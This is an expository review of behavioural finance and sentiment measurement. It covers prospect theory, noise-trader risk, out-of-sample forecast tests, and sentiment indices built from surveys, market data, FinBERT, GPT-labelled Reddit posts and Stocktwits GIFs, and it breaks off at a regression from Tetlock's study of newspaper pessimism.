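# Investor Sentiment and Irrational Behaviour in Machine-Learning Models of Finance

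## What counts as irrational behaviour in a financial market, and how can it move prices?

Behavioural finance is the study of how psychology affects investors and the prices at which they trade. It developed in opposition to a simpler view, dominant in the later twentieth century, that share prices already reflect all public information and that better-informed traders correct any mispricing because they can profit from it. In machine learning, a program finds patterns in data and uses them to predict new cases. Finance researchers apply it to share returns, individual investors' choices and the risk of loss. A practical question for both fields is whether including psychological factors in a model improves its forecasts. The answer depends on what counts as a mistake and on whether individuals' mistakes persist in market prices.

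### The rational benchmark

Economists use the word "irrational" narrowly. An investor can lose money, or hold an eccentric portfolio, and still be rational. The rational benchmark combines a rule for choosing with a rule for believing. The rule for choosing is expected utility. If a gamble pays x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its worth is

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

where u measures how much the person values each level of final wealth. Somebody for whom the second 1,000 adds less than the first will turn down a fair bet, and the theory has no quarrel with that; caution is a taste. It does require that probabilities enter at face value and that the wording of an offer makes no difference.

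The rule for believing is Bayes' rule, which fixes how far new evidence E should shift the probability of a hypothesis H:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose an investor gives a company a 30% chance of entering a spell of fast growth. Fast-growing companies report good earnings 80% of the time and other companies 40% of the time. After one good report, the probability should rise to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.28), or about 46%. An investor who jumps to 80% has overreacted, and one who stays at 30% has ignored the news. In a real market, the 80% and 40% rates aren't known, so a researcher who calls a belief irrational usually has to assume what the correct belief was.

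Irrational choices are easier to identify, even among professionals. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 156 money managers to choose between bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones share index. In one problem, the managers could take a certain $25,000 or a bet that paid $25,000 if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35 points, and $75,000 if it rose by more. Most of them (68%) chose the certain $25,000. A second problem removed the $25,000 that both options paid if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, and 77% then preferred the chance of $75,000. Expected utility theory requires the same choice in both problems, because the same amount was removed from both options. Yet 53% of the managers switched from the safer option to the riskier one.

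### Prospect theory

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1979 and revised in the 1992 paper, describes what people do instead. They value gains and losses from a reference point, such as the price they paid for a share, and they feel losses more strongly. They also distort probabilities. The 1992 value function is

v(x) = x^α for a gain (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for a loss (x < 0)

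and the function that turns a probability p into a decision weight is

w⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ) for gains,

with δ in place of γ for losses. To estimate these numbers, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students compare 56 gambles with series of sure amounts. The median exponents α and β were both 0.88, so each further unit of gain or loss matters a little less than the one before. The median λ was 2.25, which makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain. With γ at 0.61 and δ at 0.69, people overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones: a 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 13%, and a 95% chance only about 79%.

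A person choosing between a sure gain of 500 and an even chance of 1,000 or nothing prefers the sure gain. It has a value of 500^0.88, about 237. The prize of 1,000 has a value of about 437, but an even chance of a gain has a weight of only 0.421, so the gamble has a value of about 184. If the amounts are losses, the same person prefers the gamble. The sure loss has a value of −2.25 × 237, about −534. An even chance of a loss has a weight of 0.454, so the gamble has a value of −2.25 × 437 × 0.454, about −446. In money, the gamble is equivalent to a sure gain of about 374 in the first case and a sure loss of about 408 in the second.

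Neither choice is irrational on its own, but the two are inconsistent if the person is first given 1,000 and then offered the choice between losses. Giving back 500 leaves 500 for certain, and the gamble leaves either 1,000 or nothing, which are the same final positions as in the choice between gains. Expected utility over final wealth therefore implies the same choice both times, whereas prospect theory predicts a reversal.

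When a gamble has several possible gains, the 1992 version applies w to cumulative probabilities. The weight on an outcome is w of the chance of doing at least that well, minus w of the chance of doing better. Extreme outcomes therefore get extra weight, and a researcher can evaluate all of a share's possible returns as one gamble.

Tversky and Kahneman's 25 students showed a strong qualitative pattern. When outcomes were likely, all of them mostly avoided risk with gains and mostly sought it with losses. When outcomes were unlikely, most did the opposite, which fits the appeal of both lottery tickets and insurance, and 22 showed the whole fourfold pattern. Individual answers were much noisier. When students met the same gamble in another session, the correlation between their two sets of answers averaged 0.55, which limits how well any model can predict one person's choices. The students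 also received a flat fee regardless of their choices, although Tversky and Kahneman argue that payment by results changes little. They report that the weighting formula works well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, but that people may either greatly overweight or neglect very small ones. Market crashes fall in that very small range. A modeller who uses the estimates of 0.88 and 2.25 to simulate stock traders is relying on a small student sample and should check that the results hold for other values.

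### Mistakes in beliefs and in trading

Overextrapolation means expecting recent trends to last longer than the data warrant. Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues (2016) based a model of asset prices on it in *Extrapolation and Bubbles*. Many investors in the model consider both an average of the asset's past price changes and a signal of how overvalued it is, and the weight they give each varies over time. Good news about the asset's future payments raises its price, the rise attracts buyers who follow the trend, and the result can be a large bubble with heavy trading.

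Overconfidence means overrating the accuracy of one's own information or judgement. Suppose an investor thinks a share is worth 100, and her own research, which is exactly as reliable as her earlier estimate, suggests 120. By Bayes' rule, her new estimate should be 110. If she believes her research is four times as reliable as it is, her estimate will be 116. Another overconfident investor whose research suggests a lower value will make too low an estimate, and the two will trade with each other more than their information justifies.

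The disposition effect is the tendency to sell assets that have gained and keep those that have lost. Prospect theory offers one explanation, in which the owner of a share that has fallen below its purchase price faces something like the choice between losses described above and prefers to gamble on a recovery. This explanation assumes that the purchase price is the reference point. Investors might instead sell winners to stop one holding from dominating the portfolio, or because they expect prices to reverse.

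Herding means copying other investors' trades instead of acting on one's own information. It is the hardest of these behaviours to identify from outside, because investors who react separately to the same announcement also buy at the same time. Copying can be sensible when the other traders know more.

### From individual error to market price

Irrational trading does not necessarily affect prices. Milton Friedman in 1953 and Eugene Fama in 1965 argued that informed traders bet against mistaken ones, profiting at their expense and pushing the price back towards fundamental value (what an asset is worth given the payments it is expected to make). Irrational traders would then have little influence and eventually disappear.

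*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) gives what is still the standard account of how errors reach prices. In its model, noise traders act on false signals, for instance from stockbrokers or chart-readers, that they mistake for information about value. Their errors must be shared to affect prices. If each noise trader misjudged a different small stock in a different direction, informed traders could spread their bets over many stocks and remove the mispricing at little risk. When noise traders all become pessimistic about the whole market, spreading the bets does not reduce the risk.

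An informed trader who buys at the depressed price then risks the noise traders becoming gloomier and pushing the price lower. If she has to sell before the price recovers, she loses money even though she was right about the asset's value. Professional fund managers are often in this position because clients judge them at short intervals. The trader therefore buys less than she would if the recovery were certain, and the price stays below the asset's fundamental value. Economists call such risks and costs the limits to arbitrage.

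The model makes this precise with two assets that pay the same fixed dividend r for ever. One always sells at 1. The other exists in fixed supply, so its price depends on who wants it, although its fundamental value is also 1. A share m of traders are noise traders, who misjudge the asset's next price by a random amount e, with average ē and variance s². If A measures everybody's dislike of risk, the price of the second asset is

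price = 1 + m(e − ē)/(1 + r) + mē/r − 2Am²s² / (r(1 + r)²)

The second term is the current swing in noise traders' mood, and the third is their average optimism. The last term is a discount that all traders demand because tomorrow's mood is unknown. If a fifth of traders are noise traders whose errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, r is 5% and A is 2, the discount is about 0.029. The asset then sells for about 0.97 on average, even though its dividends carry no risk and the noise traders are right on average.

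Noise traders do not necessarily go broke. If they are moderately optimistic, they hold more of the risky asset and collect more of the reward for bearing a risk that they created, so their expected return can exceed that of informed traders. De Long and colleagues caution that the extra return comes with enough extra risk to leave noise traders worse off on a correct calculation, and that a few huge winners might account for the high average while nearly everyone else ends up poor. In a version of the model where newcomers copy whichever strategy recently earned more, noise traders can persist or even take over, but they die out if newcomers also consider risk.

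The mechanism weakens as informed traders' horizons lengthen, and prices approach fundamental value if those traders are patient enough. The paper's argument is theoretical, so it does not establish how large the effect is in any actual market. Closed-end funds and laboratory markets offer suggestive evidence. Closed-end funds, whose own shares trade on an exchange, often sell for less than the investments they hold, and De Long and colleagues interpret the gap as a discount for noise-trader risk. In laboratory markets run by Vernon Smith and his collaborators, people traded an asset with a known schedule of dividends, and prices often rose far above what those dividends could repay.

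In the model, if moods eventually return to normal, assets whose prices were pushed up by optimism should later earn poor returns, and a measure of mood could help to predict them. But the mispricing persists because nobody knows when the mood will turn, so the forecast should be weak.

### Error, information or pay for risk

Investor sentiment is, in principle, optimism or pessimism that the available facts do not justify, but in practice it is whatever an index of investors' mood measures, whether the index uses surveys, market data or text. Such an index can predict returns without measuring irrationality, because it may instead reflect risk or genuine information. Hirshleifer, in *Investor Psychology and Asset Pricing*, treats expected returns as depending on both risk and misvaluation. As an example of genuine information, gloomy newspaper stories about a bank may precede a fall in its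 shares because the bank is in trouble.

Later prices partly help to separate these readings. If the shares fall and stay down, the gloom probably reflected information about value. If they recover, the fall looks like an error, but prices would also recover if investors had good reason to be afraid, demanded a higher return for holding a risky asset, and received it. Telling these two explanations apart requires more evidence, such as whether the high returns came with heavy losses in bad times, or whether the effect is concentrated in shares that informed traders find costly to trade. The distinction matters to anyone who takes the forecast as proof of irrational investors, though someone who only wants a forecast can ignore it, at least until conditions change.

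### Four ways to put psychology into a model

The most common method is to measure a mood and give it to the model as a number, such as a score for the tone of the day's financial news. A second method uses a theory's prediction as an input. The values 184 and 237 from the worked example could go into a machine-learning model that predicts people's choices, and its predictions could follow those values or depart from them where people choose differently. Both kinds of input are behavioural features, which are model inputs taken from psychology.

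Other researchers build the psychology into simulated traders. In an agent-based model, many artificial traders follow their own rules, some perhaps chasing trends and others buying whatever looks cheap, and their orders together produce a price. The aim is usually to learn which rules generate bubbles, and a model can do that well without forecasting next month's return. In the last approach, a model uses an investor's trading record to detect or predict a mistake that reflects bias, such as holding on to losing shares.

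Mood scores and simulated trend-chasers need different tests. The natural way to test a mood score is ablation, which means removing it and measuring how much accuracy the model loses. Ablation would be pointless for trend-chasers in a simulation, where the test is how closely the simulated prices match real ones.

### How to test a forecast

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to known past results. A flexible model can match the past almost perfectly by memorising chance patterns, so a good fit to the training data is weak evidence that it can predict new data. Researchers therefore run an out-of-sample test, on data that was not used to build the model. With prices, the test data must also come later than everything the model used. Otherwise the forecast has look-ahead bias, meaning it uses information that was not available at the time.

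A score also needs a baseline, the simpler model that a new model has to beat. For the return on the whole stock market the usual baseline is crude. It forecasts next month's return as the average of all past returns. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, compare a model with this baseline through the out-of-sample R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(rₜ − r̂ₜ)² / Σ(rₜ − r̄ₜ)²

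Here rₜ is the actual return in month t, r̂ₜ is the model's forecast and r̄ₜ is the historical average. Both forecasts use only data up to the month before. R² is positive if the model's squared errors are smaller than those of the historical average, and negative if they are larger. Suppose the historical average typically misses by five percentage points, so its mean squared error is 25. A model that cuts this to 24.9 has an R² of 0.4%.

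Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch found that the historical average almost always beat the standard predictors of American share returns. Campbell and Thompson traced part of this failure to estimates from short samples. In the early 1930s company earnings were high relative to share prices, which should predict good returns, but the estimated relationship had the wrong sign, so the model forecast that shares would do worse than safe assets. Ruling out such coefficients and forecasts never made the predictions worse and almost always improved them. For the ratios of earnings, dividends or book value to price, Campbell and Thompson also used a simple theory of share valuation to set the whole relationship. Monthly R² then ranged from 0.24% to 0.97%, compared with −0.66% to 0.32% without restrictions. They add that even a false theory can help if it removes more estimation noise than it adds bias. This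 may be the best argument for psychological inputs too, at least where data are scarce.

A forecast with an R² below 1% can still be useful because the market's reward for risk is also small. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the safe rate, divided by its standard deviation. For American shares since 1871, the monthly ratio is 0.108, and its square is about 1.2%. Campbell and Thompson consider an investor who trades average return off against variance. Without a forecast, her average return above the safe rate is proportional to the squared Sharpe ratio. With one, it is proportional to roughly the squared ratio plus R². A predictor with an R² of 0.43%, which they obtained by comparing share prices with ten years of average earnings, therefore raises that return by 0.43/1.2, or about 36%. For a fairly cautious investor, with a risk aversion of three, the gain is about 1.7 percentage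 points a year. Some of this gain compensates her for extra risk, because she holds more shares when the forecast is good, and the figure ignores trading costs.

The same arithmetic gives reason to doubt impressive results. Campbell and Thompson call regressions with a large R² "too profitable to believe", and a reader who sees a monthly R² of 10% should first check for look-ahead bias.

A small R² is also hard to verify. A useless predictor will on average score slightly below zero out of sample, because estimating its effect adds noise, so an R² of exactly zero is already weak evidence in a predictor's favour. In the working version of *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, Campbell and Thompson show that a variable that truly predicts returns is quite likely to do badly out of sample for an extended period. A test covering two or three years therefore cannot establish whether a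 mood index predicts returns.

Squared error also ignores whether a forecast made money, a problem that *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* discusses. If a model forecasts a return of 1%, the squared error is the same whether shares return 6% or lose 4%, although an investor who bought on the forecast gains in the first case and loses in the second. The paper proposes judging a predictor by the returns of a portfolio that trades on the direction the predictor indicates and needs no numerical forecast.

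## How is investor sentiment measured?

Researchers cannot observe investor sentiment directly, so they measure things it affects. *Investor Sentiment in the Stock Market* (Baker and Wurgler, 2007) describes how a change in sentiment might spread from investors' beliefs to their trades, then to prices, and finally to company executives, who may sell new shares when they think investors are overpaying. Researchers can measure sentiment at any of these stages, but other factors interfere at each one. People may not act on what they tell a survey. Every purchase is also somebody's sale, so inferring sentiment from trades requires deciding which side is irrational. Prices mostly reflect fundamental value, and companies issue shares for many ordinary reasons.

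### Surveys

The American Association of Individual Investors (AAII) polls its members every week. Members say whether they feel the market will go up, stay the same or go down over the next six months, according to Steve LeCompte of the research site CXO Advisory. The results are usually summarised as the bull–bear spread, the percentage who expect a rise minus the percentage who expect a fall. InvestmentNews reported 37.7% bulls and 29.9% bears for one week in October 2024, a spread of 7.8 points. That is close to the long-run average spread of about 6.5 points, based on averages of 37.5% bulls and 31% bears.

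The American Association of Individual Investors has surveyed private investors directly about share prices since 1987. The survey's weakness is its sample, because all of the association's roughly 150,000 members are invited to take part but it does not disclose how many reply (Fortune, 2025). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a jump in pessimism means that members changed their minds or that pessimistic members were more likely to reply.

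The Yale International Center for Finance's *United States Stock Market Confidence Indices*, which grew out of surveys by the economist Robert Shiller, use a purchased list of investors instead of volunteers. But they have received an average of only a little over a hundred answers per half-year, which gives a standard error of about five percentage points, so a rise in confidence from 60% to 65% could easily be chance.

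The spread also mixes unjustified pessimism with the reasonable kind. In the AAII survey that Fortune described, only 28.4% of members were bullish, but more than 57% expected tariffs to slow growth and raise prices, and they may have been right.

### Indices built from market data

Baker and Wurgler's sentiment index, one of the most widely used in finance, combines six data series that go back to the 1960s and does not rely on surveys.

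| Component | Sign in the index | Why it may reflect mood | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share turnover on the New York Stock Exchange | + | Betting on a fall costs more than buying, so irrational investors trade more when they are optimistic | Cheaper trading after 1975 |
| Closed-end fund discount | − | Private investors hold many of these funds and pay less for them when gloomy | A shift towards other kinds of fund |
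| Number of companies listing their shares for the first time | + | Demand for new companies comes and goes with enthusiasm | Real investment opportunities |
| Average first-day return on those new listings | + | Eager buyers bid far above the offer price | How banks set the offer price |
| Shares as a proportion of all new shares and bonds issued | + | Companies sell shares when investors overpay for them | Growth of the bond market |
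| Dividend premium (how much more investors pay for companies with dividends) | − | Nervous investors want a predictable income | Changes in the companies' growth prospects |

Baker and Wurgler first remove the obvious distortions. They measure turnover against its own five-year average, and they subtract from each series whatever growth in production, consumption and employment, or a recession, would predict. They then extract the first principal component, which is the single combination that captures as much of the six series' joint movement as possible:

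index = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₆x₆, with a₁² + a₂² + … + a₆² = 1

Here x₁ to x₆ are the six series on a common scale. The weights a₁ to a₆ are the ones that make the index vary as much as possible, and the condition on their squares keeps them from growing without limit. Series that move together get large weights, while a series that moves independently of the others gets a small one. For example, if the index used only turnover and the closed-end fund discount, and their correlation were −0.6, the weights would be 0.71 and −0.71, and the index would account for 80% of the variation in the pair.

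This calculation extracts whatever moves the series together, which could be the business cycle as easily as mood. Baker and Wurgler answer that the economic indicators explain little of the common movement, and that an index without the correction looks almost the same. They also point out that the index matches written accounts of past bubbles, including a high reading for 1999, but this is weaker evidence because they knew about the bubbles when they chose the components. Mutual fund flows provide better evidence because they are not used in the index. Monthly changes in sentiment had a correlation of 0.36 with investors' moves between speculative and safer share funds, and of 0.16 with their moves into share funds in general.

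Timing is a more serious problem. Three of the Baker–Wurgler index's six components (turnover, the dividend premium and first-day returns) enter with a one-year lag, because that combination best captured the components' common movement in annual data. Kazemi (2025), in *Sentiment-Induced Misvaluation and Predictability in Financial Markets*, argues that a valid index should rise while optimism is pushing prices up, and not merely precede low returns. Kazemi tested 14 indices, and the Baker–Wurgler index and two other well-known ones rarely met this condition, which suggests that they reflect past sentiment. Surveys usually moved with the market but predicted it poorly. A re-timed Baker–Wurgler index did better, but Kazemi designed it to move with twelve-month returns, so it was bound to pass that part of the test.

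### Word lists, FinBERT and large language models

The simplest way to score text is to count words from a list. *From dictionaries to AI* (Fell, Gardó and colleagues, 2026) does this for the European Central Bank's Financial Stability Reviews, in which the bank's staff assess risks to the financial system. The list has 96 positive and 295 negative terms, and the score is the share of negative words minus the share of positive ones. Anyone can repeat the count and get the same answer. But "the contraction is deepening" and "the contraction is easing" get the same score, because both contain the same negative word. Lists for social media are larger. VADER, a common one, has more than 7,500 words, phrases and emoticons, each scored for strength.

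FinBERT (Araci, 2019) classifies sentences as positive, negative or neutral. Araci started with BERT, a general language model from Google, trained it further on financial news, and then trained it to classify sentiment using roughly 4,800 sentences labelled by hand. FinBERT gives each label a probability and chooses the most probable one. It processes the whole sentence, so it can take account of context such as negation and qualification. It beat earlier methods on the two sets of financial text that Araci tried. Yang, Uy and Huang (2020) trained a separate model, also called FinBERT, on a different collection of financial text. The ECB studies described here use Araci's model.

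A large language model needs no labelled sentences, because the researcher describes the task in a written instruction, or prompt. The researcher can therefore change what the score measures by changing the prompt. Fell and colleagues prompted a GPT model to decide first whether a sentence made any judgement about financial stability. About half the sentences did. For those, the model then decided whether the sentence concerned the past or the future and whether risk was rising or falling. However, the labels can change between runs and with the wording of the prompt, and the researcher often depends on an outside company's service.

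Fell and colleagues ran all three methods on the 43 reviews published between 2004 and 2025. The word list's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with GPT's and 0.84 with FinBERT's, while the correlation between GPT's and FinBERT's was 0.73. The methods' scores therefore match fairly well on when the tone worsened, but less well on how bad it was. FinBERT's scores were closer to neutral, whereas GPT's were more negative and peaked more sharply in crises.

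GPT also gave a higher reading of risk before the 2008 financial crisis, but a model trained long after the crisis may find warnings in old text that a reader in 2007 would have overlooked. Fell and colleagues caution that the GPT series is not a benchmark of accuracy. The methods also agreed on carefully edited official prose, so their agreement is weak evidence of how well they would handle jokes.

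### A sentiment index from Reddit

In *When the crowd speaks*, a 2026 ECB working paper, Wagner and Metzler build a daily index from posts on Reddit, a discussion site made up of separate forums. They use 8.49 million posts, dated January 2015 to April 2026, from 14 forums on investing, cryptocurrency, commodities and economics. They include each post's title and body but leave out comments and images. Jokes are common on Reddit, and its best-known forum for investors, r/wallstreetbets, is full of slang, irony and boasts about reckless trades.

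GPT-5.1 labels each post as positive, negative or neutral, assigns it a topic, and gives each label a confidence score between 0 and 1. Wagner and Metzler drop posts that score below 0.7 on either label, along with posts on topics unrelated to investing. That leaves 4,156,692 posts, just under half of the original set. They acknowledge that nobody can check the confidence scores from outside.

Each remaining post gets a weight for the attention it received:

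weight = ln(1 + score) + ln(1 + comments)

The score is a post's upvotes minus its downvotes. A post with a score of 1,256 and 358 comments has a weight of 13.0, and one with a score of 10 and 10 comments has a weight of 4.8. The logarithms keep a few very popular posts from outweighing the rest. The median post on r/wallstreetbets has a score of 1 and one comment, which gives it a weight of 1.4, so the first post counts as much as about nine median posts. If the weight were score plus comments, it would count as much as about 800.

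Wagner and Metzler add up the weights of the day's positive posts and, separately, of its negative posts. They convert each total into a z-score, which is its distance from the average of the previous 365 days in standard deviations, and subtract:

index = z(positive) − z(negative)

Suppose that over the past year the positive total averaged 2,000 with a standard deviation of 800, and the negative total averaged 1,000 with a standard deviation of 500. On a day with totals of 2,800 and 1,000, the z-scores are 1 and 0, and the index is +1.

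The z-scores only partly prevent a burst of posting from looking like a change of mood. If both totals in the example doubled, to 4,000 and 2,000, the balance of opinion would be the same as on an average day, but the z-scores would be 2.5 and 2.0, and the index would rise to +0.5. The index also shows how unusual today's mood is rather than how high it is. After a year of steady euphoria, it would be about zero even if shares were badly overpriced.

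Extreme episodes distort the 365-day window used to judge whether a day is unusual. In 2021, when Reddit users helped drive up the shares of the retailer GameStop, r/wallstreetbets had 16,993 posts on its busiest day, against a median of 263. Such days stay in the window for a year and make later days seem less unusual. Wagner and Metzler recognise this problem and repeat their tests on share prices with windows of 180 and 730 days.

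The weights can also introduce look-ahead bias, because people can vote or comment on a post days after it appears, when they may already know that its author was right. When Wagner and Metzler calculated the index without weights, their results on prices still held. The two versions move closely together, so the weighting seems to make little difference.

### Repeatable labels and accurate ones

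To check the labels, Wagner and Metzler had GPT-5.1 relabel all 73,669 posts from December 2018 and December 2025 ten times. The new sentiment label matched the original in 88.9% of comparisons. Most disagreements were between neutral and another label, and only about 0.5% of comparisons switched between positive and negative. This low rate is good news because such reversals would most distort an index that subtracts one from the other.

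For 4.6% of posts, none of the ten repeats gave the original label. If the original run were just like the repeats, each of the eleven runs would be the only one to give its label about equally often, and roughly half of all posts (11 × 4.6%) would have a label that only one run gave. But 79.3% of posts received the same label every time, so only about a fifth had any disagreement. Something about the original run must have differed, although Wagner and Metzler report the same prompt and settings. The prompt covers many posts at once, so perhaps the other posts in it affect a post's label.

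A model can label a post the same way every time and still be wrong. For example, someone might write after a crash, "Great news, my portfolio is finally light enough to carry." A model that fails to detect the sarcasm will label the post positive, and may do so on every run. Averaging over thousands of posts does not help if the model consistently mislabels this kind of joke, particularly if people make it more often when prices fall.

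Testing a model's accuracy requires comparing its labels with an independent standard, such as labels from human readers. Wagner and Metzler examined a small number of posts by hand, asked the model to explain its choices, and found the explanations coherent. But a model can explain a wrong label fluently, and the paper does not report the model's accuracy against human labels.

Wagner and Metzler's conclusion that GPT-5.1 is more accurate than FinBERT therefore depends largely on how often FinBERT gave the label "neutral". Those frequent neutral labels are probably at least partly a fault, since FinBERT was trained on news, which contains little irony, slang or emojis. But the comparison was uneven because FinBERT was given only the titles, some of which are neutral when read alone, while GPT-5.1 was also given the text beneath them. A constant lean towards neutral would also matter less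 than it seems, because the z-scores compare each day with FinBERT's own past. A fair test would build an index from each set of labels and measure how far the two differ, but Wagner and Metzler dropped FinBERT before building theirs.

Even accurate labels would mix investors' mood with news. Wagner and Metzler's example of a negative post is a headline about the Dow Jones index falling 1,200 points the day after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic.

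### Whom the Reddit index represents

Wagner and Metzler compare their index with the AAII survey and with the Trading Activity Index of Charles Schwab, a large American broker. Schwab's index tracks what the broker's clients do with their money. The ages in the table are Wagner and Metzler's estimates of the median.

| | Reddit index | AAII survey | Schwab index |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Tone of posts | Expectations for the next six months | Clients' trades and holdings |
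| Frequency | Daily | Weekly | Monthly |
| Whom it covers | Speculative investors active online | Long-term investors who choose to answer | Clients of one broker |
| Median age | 23–35 | 50–60 or over | 45–65 |

About 65% of Reddit's American users are between 18 and 39, and about 63% are men. Those who post about share options may be even younger and more predominantly male. Wagner and Metzler regard this narrow group as an advantage because it was behind the speculative episodes of recent years. The index does not represent private investors as a whole, and it is unclear how many of the people who post also trade.

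The Reddit index seems to run about a week ahead of the AAII survey. Over 520 weeks from 2016 to 2025, the correlation between them was 0.39 when the Reddit reading came a week before the survey and 0.32 when it came a week after. The difference is small, since a correlation over 520 weeks has a sampling error of about 0.04 even if the weeks are independent, and the error is larger when moods persist from one week to the next, as they do. Part of the lead may also come from the survey's timetable. Members can vote at any time from Thursday to the following Wednesday, so some answers are nearly a week old when the poll closes, whereas Reddit posts are dated when they are written. The lead doesn't imply that AAII members follow Reddit, since both groups watch the same market and one may react sooner.

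Wagner and Metzler then used the Reddit index to forecast the survey's next reading:

next week's spread = a + b × this week's spread + c × this week's Reddit index

The baseline leaves out the last term. Wagner and Metzler estimated both models on data from before 2024 and tested them on the final 18% of weeks. The root mean squared error, a measure of the typical miss, fell from 10.25 to 10.13 percentage points, a cut of 1.2%. Nearly all of the forecasting power came from the survey's previous reading, and they rightly call the evidence mild.

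The test has two weaknesses. First, its z-scores use averages and standard deviations from the full sample, including the weeks that the models were supposed to forecast. This is harmless if only the finished index was rescaled, because the coefficient c would adjust and the forecasts would be identical. But if the positive and negative totals were rescaled separately before the subtraction, later data would affect the balance between them, which is a form of look-ahead bias. Second, neither model includes the previous week's market return, which might have improved the forecast as much as the sentiment index, because investors' mood follows share prices.

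Wagner and Metzler compared their index with Schwab's and looked for months in which the two diverged. The gap exceeded 1.5 standard deviations in 13 of the 84 months from 2019 to 2025. These months fall into three groups, around the GameStop episode, from mid-2021 to early 2022, and during the tariff disputes of 2025. In the middle period, Schwab's clients were putting money into steady holdings while Reddit users stayed cautious. Wagner and Metzler interpret the episodes as proof that their index captures a distinct, speculative crowd. The number of months is weak evidence, since any bell-shaped series would have about 11 of 84 months outside that range. The grouping is more persuasive, because random gaps would be scattered. However, slow-moving series also produce runs of unusual months, and it is easy to explain a period in hindsight.

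### Images, mood and news

Many investors post pictures, which the Reddit index leaves out. *GIFfluence* (Gu, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2025) builds an index from GIFs, the short looping animations people use to express reactions. The data come from Stocktwits, a social network for investors, and cover September 2020 to October 2024. Users can mark a post as bullish or bearish, so the researchers don't have to guess the poster's view of the market.

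Each GIF's score is the number of posts containing it that were declared bullish, minus the number declared bearish, divided by the total number of posts containing it. A rocket animation that has appeared in 100 posts, 40 declared bullish and 10 bearish, scores 0.30. The day's index is the average score of the GIFs posted, so a day with 60 rockets and 40 copies of a GIF that scores −0.10 has an index of 0.14. Gu and colleagues use only declarations made up to that day, which avoids look-ahead bias, and they leave out GIFs with fewer than five declarations. The method can score a post whose author declared no view, but it makes a GIF look neutral if its users seldom declare one.

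An earlier image index came from a model trained on 882 photographs from Twitter and applied to 148,823 news photographs from the *Wall Street Journal*. Gu and colleagues object that hired raters, unlike Stocktwits users, rarely invest, so they may not see a picture as an investor would.

Users' declarations also allow a check that the Reddit labels lack. Gu and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can process images, rate the emotional tone of the most common 1% of GIFs. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.306 with the scores from users' declarations, or 0.537 when each GIF was counted only as positive or negative. This agreement is better described as moderate than as high, which is how Gu and colleagues describe it, because even the higher figure leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained. Some of the disagreement may not be error, because GPT-4o rated emotion while users declared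 a market view, and someone predicting a crash can post a laughing face.

Gu and colleagues also compared their index with five others: the Baker–Wurgler index, the University of Michigan's consumer survey, the tone of traditional news, VADER scores for Stocktwits posts, and the bullish and bearish declarations on posts without GIFs. Correlations between pairs of measures ranged from 0.16 to 0.49. Even the most closely correlated pair shared only about a quarter of their variation, so a result found with one sentiment index may not hold for another.

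Gu and colleagues tested which sentiment measures captured mood by comparing each with cloudy weather, tighter COVID restrictions, and the months when people tend to be cheerful or low. They also compared each with the share of companies whose earnings met or beat forecasts, as a measure of genuine news. The GIF index was lower on cloudy days, when restrictions tightened, and in September and October, and it had no significant link with earnings. The consumer survey, news tone and plain declarations all rose with good earnings, so they partly reflect genuine news.

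This is the most direct attempt in any of these studies to separate mood from news, and it favours the GIF index, but the separation is incomplete. Tighter COVID restrictions depressed people and also hurt companies, so a fall in sentiment when the restrictions were announced could have been a reasonable response to bad news. Earnings are also only one kind of information. The Baker–Wurgler index moved in the expected direction with all the indicators of mood, but never significantly. It is monthly, and the sample's 50 months are too few to detect a modest relationship.

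## Does investor sentiment predict prices?

Sentiment can be related to prices in several ways, and each needs its own evidence. An index may only move with prices, because a falling market makes investors gloomy. It may forecast them, so that today's reading improves a guess about future returns. Or investors may be able to profit from the forecast after paying trading costs. Most sentiment indices move with prices, and several have forecast small changes over the next few days, but there is little evidence of profits after costs.

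### Which shares sentiment affects

Baker and Wurgler (2006), in *Investor Sentiment and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, predicted that a wave of optimism or pessimism would have the largest effect on shares that are hard to value and hard to arbitrage. Shares in a young company with no profits are usually both. The company has no long record of earnings that investors could use to check an optimistic valuation, and a trader who expects the price to fall must borrow the shares to sell them, which can be expensive.

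Baker, Wang and Wurgler (2008), in *How Does Investor Sentiment Affect the Cross-Section of Stock Returns?*, compared their sentiment index at the start of each period with the returns that followed. They report that after low readings, small, young, volatile, unprofitable and non-dividend-paying companies earned relatively high returns, as did companies that were growing extremely fast or in distress. After high readings, all these groups earned relatively low returns.

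Baker and Wurgler (2004), in an earlier version of the paper, thought it unlikely that volatile shares earn more because they are riskier, since the usual pattern weakened or fully reversed after high sentiment. Risk could explain why volatile shares sometimes earn less than stable ones only if volatile shares became the safer investment when sentiment was high.

This is a forecast about some shares relative to others, so the whole market could rise or fall after a high reading without contradicting it. The forecast is hard to profit from because the shares that optimism inflates most are costly to sell short. Sentiment in this index also moves in long waves, so several decades of monthly data contain only a few independent episodes. Kazemi's finding that the index tends to reflect past sentiment does not undermine the forecast, but it weakens the case that the index measures current optimism.

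### Newspaper pessimism and the reversal test

Tetlock (2007), in *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment*, studied a shorter horizon. He used "Abreast of the Market", a daily *Wall Street Journal* column that explained the day's share-price movements. A program counted how many words in the columns from 1984 to 1999 fell into each of 77 categories from a psychological dictionary. Tetlock then extracted the single combination of categories that varied most. It tracked negative words and words implying weakness, and he called it pessimism. To avoid look-ahead bias, he calculated each year's category weights from the previous year's columns.

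His main regression was

return(t) = a + Σ bₖ return(t−k) + Σ cₖ pessimism(t−k) + Σ dₖ volume(t−k) + controls + error

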